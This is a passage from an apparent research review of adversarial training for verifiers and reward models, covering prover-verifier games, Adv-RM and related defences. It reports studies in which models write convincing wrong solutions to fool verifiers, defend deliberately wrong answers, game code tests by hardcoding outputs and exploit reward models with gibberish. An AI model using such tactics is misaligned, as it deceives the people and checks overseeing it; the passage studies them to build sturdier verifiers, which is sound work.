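All these results come from one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Every problem had a known answer, which was needed to label the verifier's training solutions and to check whether the sneaky prover had really made a mistake when calculating its reward. The method therefore can't be used as it stands on tasks where nobody knows the answer, which are the tasks for which developers most want a learned verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they did not test this.

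Relying on known answers also means that a solution counts as sound if its final answer is correct, as in the 2021 recipe. A sneaky prover gets no reward for a correct answer with a broken argument, so the verifier never gets such a solution from it labelled as flawed.

The method's success also depended on the verifier's size and the provers' rewards. Verifiers much smaller than a thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable, and those as large as the prover stopped improving over the rounds. Some rewards led the two provers to write in such different styles that the verifier may have learned to tell them apart by style instead of checking the mathematics.

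### A reproduction with open models

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reproduced the 2024 game with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier. Kim and Lee ended the experiment in round 4, after the sneaky prover had trained for eight passes through its data without reaching the helpful prover's average score. This agrees with the original finding that later verifiers are harder to fool, even though the verifier in this experiment was about a fifth of the prover's size.

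In their reproduction, Kim and Lee used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and trained the verifier to classify single solutions instead of comparing pairs. They also changed the sneaky prover's training by giving it the correct answer and rescaling its rewards, because training was otherwise too slow. The verifier still became harder to fool, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the details they changed. But Kim and Lee did not attack the verifier with separately trained provers, so its resistance could partly be a side effect of the shared weights.

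The legibility tax was much larger than in the original. The helpful prover solved 22.3% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee give the original figures as about 60% and 80%. They suggest the loss may also come from the prover having no room to reason before writing its solution.

Their own version of the game divides the helpful prover's work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that is easy to check, and is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. The combined system solved 56.9% of test problems, losing almost none of the solver's accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more steps to become convincing in round 2 than in round 1.

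Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. By round 8, the helpful translator calculates that the library lent 126 books today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator does the same calculation but answers 126. Because the two solutions contain nearly the same reasoning, the verifier has to do the addition itself to tell them apart. In this case at least, the game seems to have shortened the solution by removing the most important step.

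### A dispute over the theorem

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, dispute the scope of the 2021 theorem, which applies only when a verifier exists that never accepts a false claim. In theoretical computer science, interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing the verifier a small chance of error. They count a proof system as valid if its worst error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. They argue that under this more realistic definition, an equilibrium of the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid system.

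Their example supports only part of this. It shows that a valid system need not be an equilibrium, because the prover can gain by being more deceptive even though the verifier's error stays within the allowed limit. But the invalid system they present as an equilibrium isn't one, because the prover could lower its loss by switching to another available strategy.

Their broader concern is still reasonable, since the 2021 game minimises the verifier's average loss. Suppose 99% of claims are true. A verifier that makes mistakes on 30% of true claims and 30% of false ones is valid, but its average error is 30%. A verifier that accepts everything is not valid, because its error rate on false claims is 100%, but its average error is only 1%, so minimising average error favours it. The same could happen in the 2024 game if no verifier can reach zero loss, although training on balanced numbers of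 correct and incorrect solutions makes such an extreme case less likely.

Hammond and Adam-Day replace the average loss with the worst loss on any input and let the verifier ask the prover questions over several turns. They prove that approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this new game correspond exactly to valid proof systems. But neural networks are hard to train against the worst-case loss, and their experiments don't use the more advanced methods they propose for it.

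They tested several versions of the game on Python programs, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. For each programming problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. Over eight rounds, they retrained both models from their original weights on all earlier conversations, as in the 2024 method.

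Every version improved modestly on the accuracy of a verifier trained alone. The largest improvement, about 11%, came when the verifier could question one or two provers. Most versions also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, a rough measure of worst-case error. But some of the advantage came from a weakness in the lone verifier's training. When the team replaced some of the verifiers' guesses with true labels during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate.

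This experiment tests a narrower form of adaptation than the 2024 one, because the buggy programs form a fixed pool and only the prover's arguments about them change. The modest gains are therefore weak evidence of how a verifier would benefit from an adversary that writes new bugs.

### How many corrections a verifier needs

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a theoretical way to limit how many mistakes a verifier makes while it learns. Suppose the right verifier is on a finite list of |H| candidates, and the learner finds out the correct answer after each judgement. The learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining candidates. It therefore makes at most about log₂|H| mistakes, or about 20 with a million candidates. The bound holds for any sequence of solutions, including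 one chosen by an adversary that adapts after every judgement.

A stricter learner can avoid ever accepting a flawed solution, even while it is learning, by accepting only solutions that all the remaining candidates accept. It then errs only by rejecting correct solutions, but each mistake might eliminate only one candidate, so the general bound on mistakes rises to |H| − 1. With a million candidates, that is up to 999,999 mistakes instead of about 20, though some lists of candidates allow far fewer. Balcan and colleagues found a similar gap for learning from fixed data. When each training problem comes with only one of its many correct solutions, the number of examples needed to learn a verifier that never accepts a flawed solution can grow in proportion to |H| instead of log |H|.

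The smaller bound offers some hope that a few well-chosen corrections could be enough. Each successful attack in a prover-verifier game produces solutions that the current verifier misjudges, and these are the examples that eliminate candidate verifiers. But training a neural network on a mistake doesn't eliminate every set of weights that would repeat it, and a small network may have no set of weights that judges every solution correctly.

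### Later variants without verifier retraining

Later work also uses the helpful and sneaky roles for other purposes. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches for evidence and another answers from it. In an idealised version of the system, a helpful searcher supplies the easiest evidence that is sufficient for an answer, and a sneaky one supplies the hardest. The sneaky searcher wins when the answering model wrongly declines to answer, so it looks for good evidence that the model will reject. This differs from the sneaky prover, which tries to get the verifier to accept bad solutions.

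Other recent systems keep both models frozen and have them discuss an answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes no formal claim of completeness or soundness, since a frozen prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and a frozen verifier may miss the flaw. It hides the verifier's reasoning from the prover to make it harder for the prover to tailor its arguments to that verifier.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) measured how often such a verifier is fooled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them without being told about the deception. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. When the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 of 198, or 9.1%. The difference is small enough to be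 due to chance.

These rates cover two prompted strategies, and the prover never learned from the verifier's decisions. In the 2024 game, sneaky provers became convincing only after many steps of training against the verifier's scores. A prompted test therefore resembles the start of that training, and a low rate of deception at that point doesn't show how quickly the rate would rise with training.

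## Adaptive opponents that did not make the verifier stronger

In the main run of the 2024 prover-verifier game, verifiers became harder to exploit from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues also tried other rewards and verifier sizes. In some of those runs, the verifier improved little or not at all, even though a prover still trained against the current verifier in every round.

### A reward closer to the theory

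One alternative is the Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) reward:

R_CGC(z) = V(x, z) if solution z fits the prover's role, and −2 otherwise,

where V is the verifier's score. In practice, scores stay above −2, so CGC meets both of the theorem's conditions on the reward. The main reward, SRC, breaks them, so on paper CGC is the better choice.

The difference appears early in training, when the sneaky prover still solves many problems correctly. Suppose it writes two correct and two wrong solutions to one problem.

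| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1 | −1.25 |

Under SRC, neither wrong solution earns more than the average reward, because neither convinces the verifier more than the average solution does. Under CGC, both wrong solutions earn more than the average reward, even though one of them is the least convincing of the four. CGC therefore teaches the sneaky prover to produce wrong solutions before it learns to make them convincing. Kirchner and colleagues saw this in training, where the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly and its verifier scores rose more slowly than under SRC.

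Each CGC round trained the prover until the sneaky role was right less than 5% of the time and the verifier scored its wrong solutions as high as the helpful role's correct ones. If the verifier were improving, this should take more steps each round. But the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5.

They caution that their settings may not have suited CGC, or that it may need more rounds. They had tuned the share of solutions from each earlier round for SRC, then reused those shares for CGC. They still consider CGC a strong attack for testing finished verifiers, so the problem seems to lie in what the next verifier learns from CGC's solutions.

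### Style as a stand-in for correctness

They suggest this happens because the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settle into different styles. Most helpful solutions in the verifier's training data are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can do well by recognising the style, without checking the mathematics.

To see how different the styles were, they trained a very small discriminator to tell whether the helpful or the sneaky role had written a solution. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of prover training and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Under SRC, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under CGC, it stayed high throughout training.

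This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The discriminator shows only that a verifier could have used style. Under SRC, the two roles became almost perfectly separable in the first round, yet later verifiers still improved. Cause and effect might also be reversed, since a verifier that checks the mathematics better may force the sneaky prover to write more like the helpful one. In later rounds, the sneaky prover's solutions took longer to become mostly wrong, so the roles may have looked alike for part of the last round because both were writing correct solutions.

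In theory, the game should correct a verifier that relies on style. If the verifier accepts anything in the helpful style, the sneaky prover's best response is to write wrong solutions in that style, and the next verifier trains on those solutions labelled as wrong. In practice, the sneaky prover may instead learn something easier, such as another distinctive style that the current verifier does not yet reject. The next verifier can then learn to reject that style without getting better at mathematics, which would explain why several rounds of CGC brought no improvement.

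Balancing the data overall doesn't remove the shortcut. Suppose 90% of helpful solutions are correct, 95% of sneaky ones are wrong, and the verifier trains on equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions. The rule "accept the helpful style" is then right 92.5% of the time. If each style had equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the same rule would be right only half the time. Balancing each style is possible but takes a lot of sampling, because a sneaky prover with 5% accuracy has to write about 20 solutions for each correct one.

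The clues can be obvious. In one example from Kim and Lee, the untrained sneaky translator's output introduces a solution that "leads to a different answer" and ends with "I'm sure the verifier will be absolutely convinced!" A verifier could reject this without reading the calculation. By round 8, the sneaky translator's solution to the same problem has no such remarks. Kim and Lee also give each round twice the weight of the one before, so when the verifier trains on four rounds of solutions, the first round makes up only a fifteenth of the mixture. A fixed pool made by prompting a model once for flawed solutions would keep these clues at full weight.

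### The same shortcut in a fixed pool

A fixed pool has this problem whenever its correct and wrong solutions come from different sources, such as a textbook for the correct ones and a language model for the wrong ones. The closest measurements come from document search, where a model learns to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared irrelevant documents taken from a real collection with ones that a language model wrote to look relevant.

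The trained model scored 68.8 out of 100 on one benchmark and 77.2 on another when the irrelevant documents in its training data were real, but 0.00 and 0.02 when they were all generated. In the second case the relevant documents were real, so the model could separate the two kinds by origin, which doesn't help at test time because all the documents are real. Many generated documents were also vague or off topic, which added to the problem.

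Mixing both kinds of irrelevant document raised the score slightly on one benchmark and lowered it on the other three, by up to 3.6 points. The model soon learned to recognise the generated documents, and their weight in the training loss fell more than a thousandfold. Their effect on the model's parameters did not shrink in proportion, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect pushed the model towards detecting where a document came from.

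They repaired the data without an adversary. A language model first listed what made a document relevant, then changed one of those things and kept the rest. They also added a training term that discouraged the model being trained from scoring documents by source. That model beat one trained only on real documents on all four benchmarks, by 1 to 3 points. Some of the damage from a style shortcut can therefore be avoided at level 0, at least in search, where nobody was optimising a policy against the scores.

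Taking correct and wrong solutions from the same model may not be enough, because they can still differ in tone. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on correct and incorrect attempts at software repairs. It often relied on stylistic features, and the agent's written thoughts could influence it more than the final code change. Selecting attempts with this verifier levelled off at about 43% of problems solved, as did selecting them by running tests. Combining the two methods raised this to 51%, which suggests that the tests caught mistakes the verifier missed.

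A verifier trained on a pool can also learn to make little use of the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the smaller Skywork process reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions, which raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. With the question deleted from the verifier's input, accuracy was still 66.1%. If every solution in the training data is a real attempt at its question, a verifier can do well on that data without checking that the solution addresses the question.

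Even a slight imbalance in the training data may matter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined human preference data behind several popular reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The study then added jargon to answers, changing as little else as possible. On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. Training on extra examples in which the answer with the feature loses reduced average disagreement across jargon and four other features from 39.4% to 32.5%. These features involve taste as well as correctness, and the fix works only for features that a developer has thought of.

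A model doesn't always learn the shortcuts in its training data, however. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns and kept those that predicted the labels in a dataset of sentence pairs. They then edited each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and measured whether a trained classifier changed its prediction. One classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns, and another trained on the same data relied on six. The same kind of edit could show whether the CGC verifiers relied on style.

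If a verifier relies on style, a policy can learn to produce that style. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both could still improve at the task after a delay, because the checker also required a correct answer. The danger is much greater when an incorrect answer in the right style can earn reward.

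Developers can look for such shortcuts before training a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a check in which another model rewrote every answer in a dataset, and reward models still preferred the same answers. Developers can also match the two classes on everything except the property of interest. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a discriminator learns to tell a model's answers from human ones, and the only model answers it trains on are those that a separate verifier has passed. Otherwise it could succeed by spotting obvious errors. A correctness verifier instead needs correct and wrong solutions that match in style.

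Solutions matched in style would still differ in their mistakes. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges 224 exam solutions by high-school students and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's marks were off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the models'. Changing the surface style did not close this gap. The students' errors were more varied, so a verifier trained on model-written mistakes could still be unprepared for errors from another source, even if their style were neutral.

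### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The 2024 game also depended on how much pretraining computation the verifier had relative to the prover. Training behaved much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. In a solution to a problem about a father's age, one such prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts", added up the ages in dollars and answered 385, when the correct answer was 45.

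Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. If so, cleaner data would help it only a little, whether the pool is fixed or adaptive, because removing one style shortcut could leave it relying on the next easiest feature.

At the other extreme, a verifier with as much computation as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The provers solved many problems, but their solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. A fixed pool would not avoid this, because a policy trained against the verifier later would have the same advantage. A large verifier may also start out harder to exploit, leaving less room for improvement, but this would not explain why the solutions were hard to read.

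They can't rule out that poor settings caused both failures. Kim and Lee offer a little more evidence on small verifiers. In a preliminary run using a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, they saw only limited improvement in the solutions' readability.

### One policy that only maximises the score

The third variant, which Kirchner and colleagues call iterative goodharting, has no separate roles. A single policy receives the verifier's score as its reward, whether or not its solution is correct. They train the policy until its accuracy falls below 20%, then add equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout the run to the next verifier's training mixture. The CGC game is level 3, but this method is level 2 because the flaws come from the current policy.

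The goodharting reward breaks the theorem's conditions even more plainly than SRC does, since it ignores correctness. It still worked better than CGC in one respect, because overoptimisation generally began after more steps in later rounds. The two runs used different stopping rules, so their step counts are not directly comparable, but more adaptation clearly did not guarantee a better result. One possible reason is that goodharting takes correct and wrong solutions from the same policy, which removes the difference in style between two roles.

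Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's computation gained the most. Up to 1%, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the policy could no longer overoptimise them within 8,000 steps. Smaller verifiers and the one with as much computation as the prover gained less, and the 0.1% verifier showed some decline between rounds. The team had tuned the data mixture at 0.1%, so tuning can't explain the better results at medium sizes.

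The gains did not transfer reliably to other attackers. When the team attacked the smaller of these verifiers with sneaky provers trained on the SRC or CGC reward, resistance rose in some rounds but not in others. A likely reason is that the two kinds of opponent are trained to find different errors. A policy that only maximises the score gets no extra reward for replacing a correct solution with a wrong one that scores the same, so it mainly finds wrong solutions that outscore correct ones, whereas a sneaky prover benefits from any wrong solution that scores well.

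This matters for anyone who reuses the collected solutions as a fixed pool. The pool would contain flaws that one kind of optimisation found. If the verifier had also learned to reject those solutions by their style, it might accept the same mistakes from a policy that wrote in another style.

The verifiers also got better over the rounds at choosing correct solutions from balanced sets, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform as training rewards. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers for software repairs that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When each was used as a training reward, one produced steady improvement and the other led to collapse. The better verifier's AUC for telling successful repairs from failed ones was 0.095 higher, and its scores matched the real chance of success about three times as closely.

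After goodharting, people's accuracy at judging the policy's solutions showed no significant change across the three rounds that Kirchner and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence that the method can't help people, because it comes from the flawed pilot study with ten contractors and from a verifier with about 0.1% of the prover's computation. At that size, goodharting had barely helped the verifier either.

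## Two rounds of adversarial training for general reward models

The prover-verifier games depend on an answer key, but most reward models judge responses to requests that have none, such as a request for career advice or a short story. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model in place of the key. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low, then trains the first model to reject them. A 2016 proposal called for people to check what such an adversary finds, but the team considered this too expensive and difficult. Adv-RM is a level 3 method because an adversary trains against the current reward model in every round.

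### The adversary's reward

Call the reward model under attack R₁ and the other one R₂, with both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a response y to a prompt x, the adversary earns

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting policy's responses to that prompt. C is a constant meant to make the second case always worse than the first. The team tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

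If λ is 10 and the threshold is 0, a response that scores 1 from R₁ and −2 from R₂ gets a reward of 21. A response that scores 3 and 1 gets −7, even though R₁ scores it higher. The adversary therefore learns mainly to find responses that R₂ scores low, and only has to keep R₁'s score above average. With equal weights, it could get enough reward from good responses that R₁ slightly overrates.

The team first tested the attack with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The two 8-billion-parameter proxies differed only in the random order of their training data. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if R₁ scored the response above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all test prompts. Success on the training prompts fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

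For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy against R₁ for three times the training length that gave the best results. Its responses met the same criterion on only 1% to 3% of prompts. Most responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. A level 2 pool from this policy would have contained very few of the severe flaws that the adversary found.

### From disagreement to labels

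After training the adversary, the team keeps only the responses that R₁ scores above the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They pair each one with a response from the starting policy that R₁ rates above average, and label the ordinary response as preferred and the adversary's as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the attack on the new model.

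R₂ is probably right and R₁ wrong in these cases, though the procedure doesn't prove it. Two reward models with similar training usually agree on familiar responses, so a large disagreement suggests that a response is unlike the training data. Such responses are more often bad than good, and a very low score from R₂ makes it even more likely that the response is bad.

In the synthetic test, disagreement correlated with the gold score at −0.70 on the adversary's responses, but at only −0.05 on ordinary ones. A large disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of a bad response, but a small one is almost no help in judging quality.

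It is not entirely clear whether these correlations use the plain gap between the models or the version weighted by λ, because the paper uses the same symbol for both. The plain gap seems more likely, because with λ near 10 the weighted version is mostly R₂'s score with the sign reversed, and any useful reward model's scores should correlate with quality on ordinary responses.

Direct checks of the labels are more convincing. In the synthetic test, the gold model rated the adversary's response as the worse one at least 99% of the time. The team also attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and had four people judge 50 pairs for each attack method. The judges agreed with the label on 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs. They could also call a pair a tie, so not all of the remaining labels were reversed. The team did not retrain these three models, and tested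 the defence only on reward models with 8 billion parameters.

A language model would have been a less reliable source of labels in at least one case. Llama 405B's judgments matched only 24% of the labels for the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while people's judgments matched 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the responses that fool the reward model may also fool language models used as judges.

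Each large reward model had its own weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion one to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. However, the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model used the 70-billion one as R₂, so the adversary lost reward for any response that fooled both. The failure of these attacks to transfer to the 70-billion model is therefore largely a result of the method, and only weak evidence that reward models share few flaws.

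### Ensembles and borrowed responses

The team compared Adv-RM with three defences that need no adversary. Two of these use an ensemble of reward models. One rewards the policy with the ensemble's average score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from that average. The penalty applies to every response, whereas Adv-RM uses disagreement only where it is extreme. The near-zero correlation on ordinary responses suggests that the penalty may mostly add noise early in training.

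*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", proposed the other defence. It starts from the fact that both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by measuring length and ignoring the prompt.

RRM breaks this link by borrowing responses from other prompts. Each original pair gets four borrowed responses, two that people preferred and two that they rejected. Each original response counts as better than every borrowed one, which gives eight new comparisons, and any two borrowed responses count as tied, which gives six more. A long or neatly formatted response is then about as likely to lose as to win, unless it answers the question.

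Liu and colleagues took a random half of these comparisons and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This increased the training data from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. Their version is partly level 1 because an earlier reward model helped choose the examples. Bukharin and colleagues appear to have used a simpler, level 0 version with randomly drawn responses, adding two, three or five times the original amount of data.

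RRM had already done well under best-of-n selection. The answers it chose from 64 candidates beat GPT-4's 62.8% of the time after adjusting for length, compared with 40.5% for those chosen by an ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues also used RRM to label data for DPO, but they did not train a policy against it with reinforcement learning.

In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments on real preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM was a strong baseline, but training with it did not stay stable for as long as with Adv-RM. In the synthetic test, Adv-RM matched or beat every alternative on the gold score, though its best score was only slightly higher than the ordinary reward model's. Most of the benefit came later in training, after the other policies had begun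 to decline.

The value of adversarial training depends on whether developers can tell when to stop. With the ordinary reward model, performance peaked after about 50 steps in the synthetic test and 80 on real data. A developer who could spot the peak would lose little by stopping there, but developers without an answer key usually can't measure true quality, so adversarial training gives them a much larger margin for error.

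RRM's success also shows that a training example can help even if it doesn't fool the current verifier. When used as an attack, borrowed responses didn't fool the ordinary reward model on any of the 128 prompts, yet training on such responses made the reward model considerably more robust.

But borrowed responses can't cover every flaw. For example, a response that repeats the prompt is on topic, so learning to reject off-topic text won't help much against it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) suggests that this kind of augmentation can be coarse, and instead trains on examples that change particular qualities of an answer.

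The experiment also did not test a fixed pool of equally bad responses written by a frozen model. Such a pool might have given some of the same benefit, as a fixed but varied pool did for one judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

### How much adversarial data, and at what cost

In the synthetic test, policies did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 adversarial examples, and did worse when it had trained on more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the adversary's responses because they are too alike.

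The preferred responses in these pairs all come from the starting policy and the rejected ones all come from the adversary, so the reward model could also learn to tell them apart by style rather than quality. The same shortcut may have spoiled some prover-verifier games. It matters less when the style is itself the flaw, as with gibberish, but training on many of these pairs could still teach the model to penalize harmless features that the adversary's responses share.

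Two rounds gave the best policies on real data, and further rounds added little. The computing cost was 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The stated running times account for the difference:

| Stage | GPU-hours each | Ordinary training | Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Train an adversary | 192 | 0 | 2 |
| Train the final policy | 192 | 1 | 1 |
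| Total | | 224 | 672 |

These stages total exactly 672 GPU-hours, which seems to exclude training R₂. A developer without a suitable second model would need at least another 32 GPU-hours. At the same rates, training a policy with RRM would take at most about 384 GPU-hours, even with five times the original data added. The team did not compare the methods using equal compute, so a larger ensemble or a larger reward model might have been a better use of the extra GPU-hours.

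The gain barely showed on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The score rose from 83.29 to 83.99, with small declines on ordinary chat and safety and small gains on harder chat and reasoning. The team had also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoints to keep, so it wasn't a fully independent test.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar mismatch between a reward model's validation loss and the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained reward models against several kinds of altered text at once. At the highest training strength, the reward model had a worse loss on unaltered validation data than one without adversarial training. But a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the adversarially trained model, by 46.5%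 to 42.5% under a weak KL penalty and 45.8% to 38.9% under a stronger one.

### When the attack stops working

Bukharin and colleagues stop after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeds. This shows only that the reward model resists that attack, with that second model and that amount of training.

The clearest gap is errors that both reward models share. With λ at 10, the adversary receives −4.5 for an ordinary response that both models score at 0.5, but −18 for a bad response that both score at 2, so its reward steers it away from shared errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that every reward model overrates.

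The two models probably share many errors when they learn from the same data. If the people who labelled the data tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, both models will learn to reward flattery, whatever order they saw the examples in.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on two flaws of this sort. One was sycophancy, which here means dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The other was gaming code tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program. These are their results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B:

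| Defence | Sycophancy | Gaming code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on their adversary's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Their full method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed much of the exploitation, but only slightly more than an ensemble average did. Beigi and colleagues blame this on the biases that both reward models inherit from their data. They tuned and ran the competing methods themselves, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, though these five defences ranked in the same order with two other base models.

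Beigi and colleagues' own method trains an adversary against a frozen reward model, along with an "auditor" that learns to recognise the adversary's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During policy training, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor checks responses throughout training. But they freeze the auditor before policy training begins, so it is as fixed as a retrained reward model. Its advantage more likely comes from its access to the activations, which may reveal an exploit that the final score does not.

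Other attacks expose a different limit of the stopping rule. Tamber and colleagues note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard attacks, and their results suggest that resistance to one attack often transfers poorly to others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to resist token swaps guided by its gradients. With up to 512 edits allowed, that attack's success rate fell from 95% to 68%. An attack using natural replacements proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although it needed more edits on average. They also found that a smaller limit on edits can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

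Meaningless text can also fool reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and used a fixed mapping to scramble its output into meaningless text. A reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2 scored at least 97.6% of the scrambled texts above GPT-5's answers. They did not attack a reward model trained with Adv-RM, but Adv-RM's adversary writes ordinary text and would be unlikely to find such strings.

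In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) avoid the blind spot for shared errors by doing without a second reward model. They train a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. As it writes, they pick from its most likely next words those that the reward model scores highly. A response is labelled bad because this policy wrote it, so a high score can count as an error even if every other reward model would make the same mistake. They also search for good responses that the reward model underrates, which Adv-RM does not do.

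This added 10% to one preference dataset of 42,537 pairs, while RRM expanded the same dataset eightfold. The resulting reward model was more robust than RRM on average across padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters, although it did slightly worse on capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. The labels can still be wrong, since a policy trained to write bad responses sometimes writes a good one. Pathmanathan and Huang say their search can't generate every failure.

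Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM's adversary as static and instead update the adversary and the verifier in short alternating turns. "Static" is a little unfair, because Adv-RM does train its adversary, though it keeps the reward model frozen while doing so. Their method also goes back to relying on reference solutions, which it compares with each step to decide whether the step is wrong.

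## A step-level critic trained against a generator of hidden errors

An adversary that writes faulty reasoning steps is useful only if developers can confirm that the steps are faulty. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check a step by having a language model continue from it and seeing whether the model still reaches the right answer, whereas Juneja and colleagues rely on reference solutions. Their method, Self-Play Critic, applies the idea of a sneaky prover to single steps instead of whole solutions. The critic learns first from a fixed set of human labels and then from an adversary's errors, so one can compare the two sources within one model.

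### How the game works

The critic and the generator both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learn from PRM800K, the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The critic reads a problem, a partial solution and the latest step, then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its first training set contains 21,800 critiques, drafted by a reasoning model, shortened by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those whose verdicts match the human labels. The generator learns from 13,000 examples of turning a correct step into an incorrect one. It picks one of five kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step.

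In the game, three language models solve problems with known answers, and the generator rewrites one step of a correct solution. The model that wrote the solution then finishes it several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counts as an error only if the model reaches the known answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

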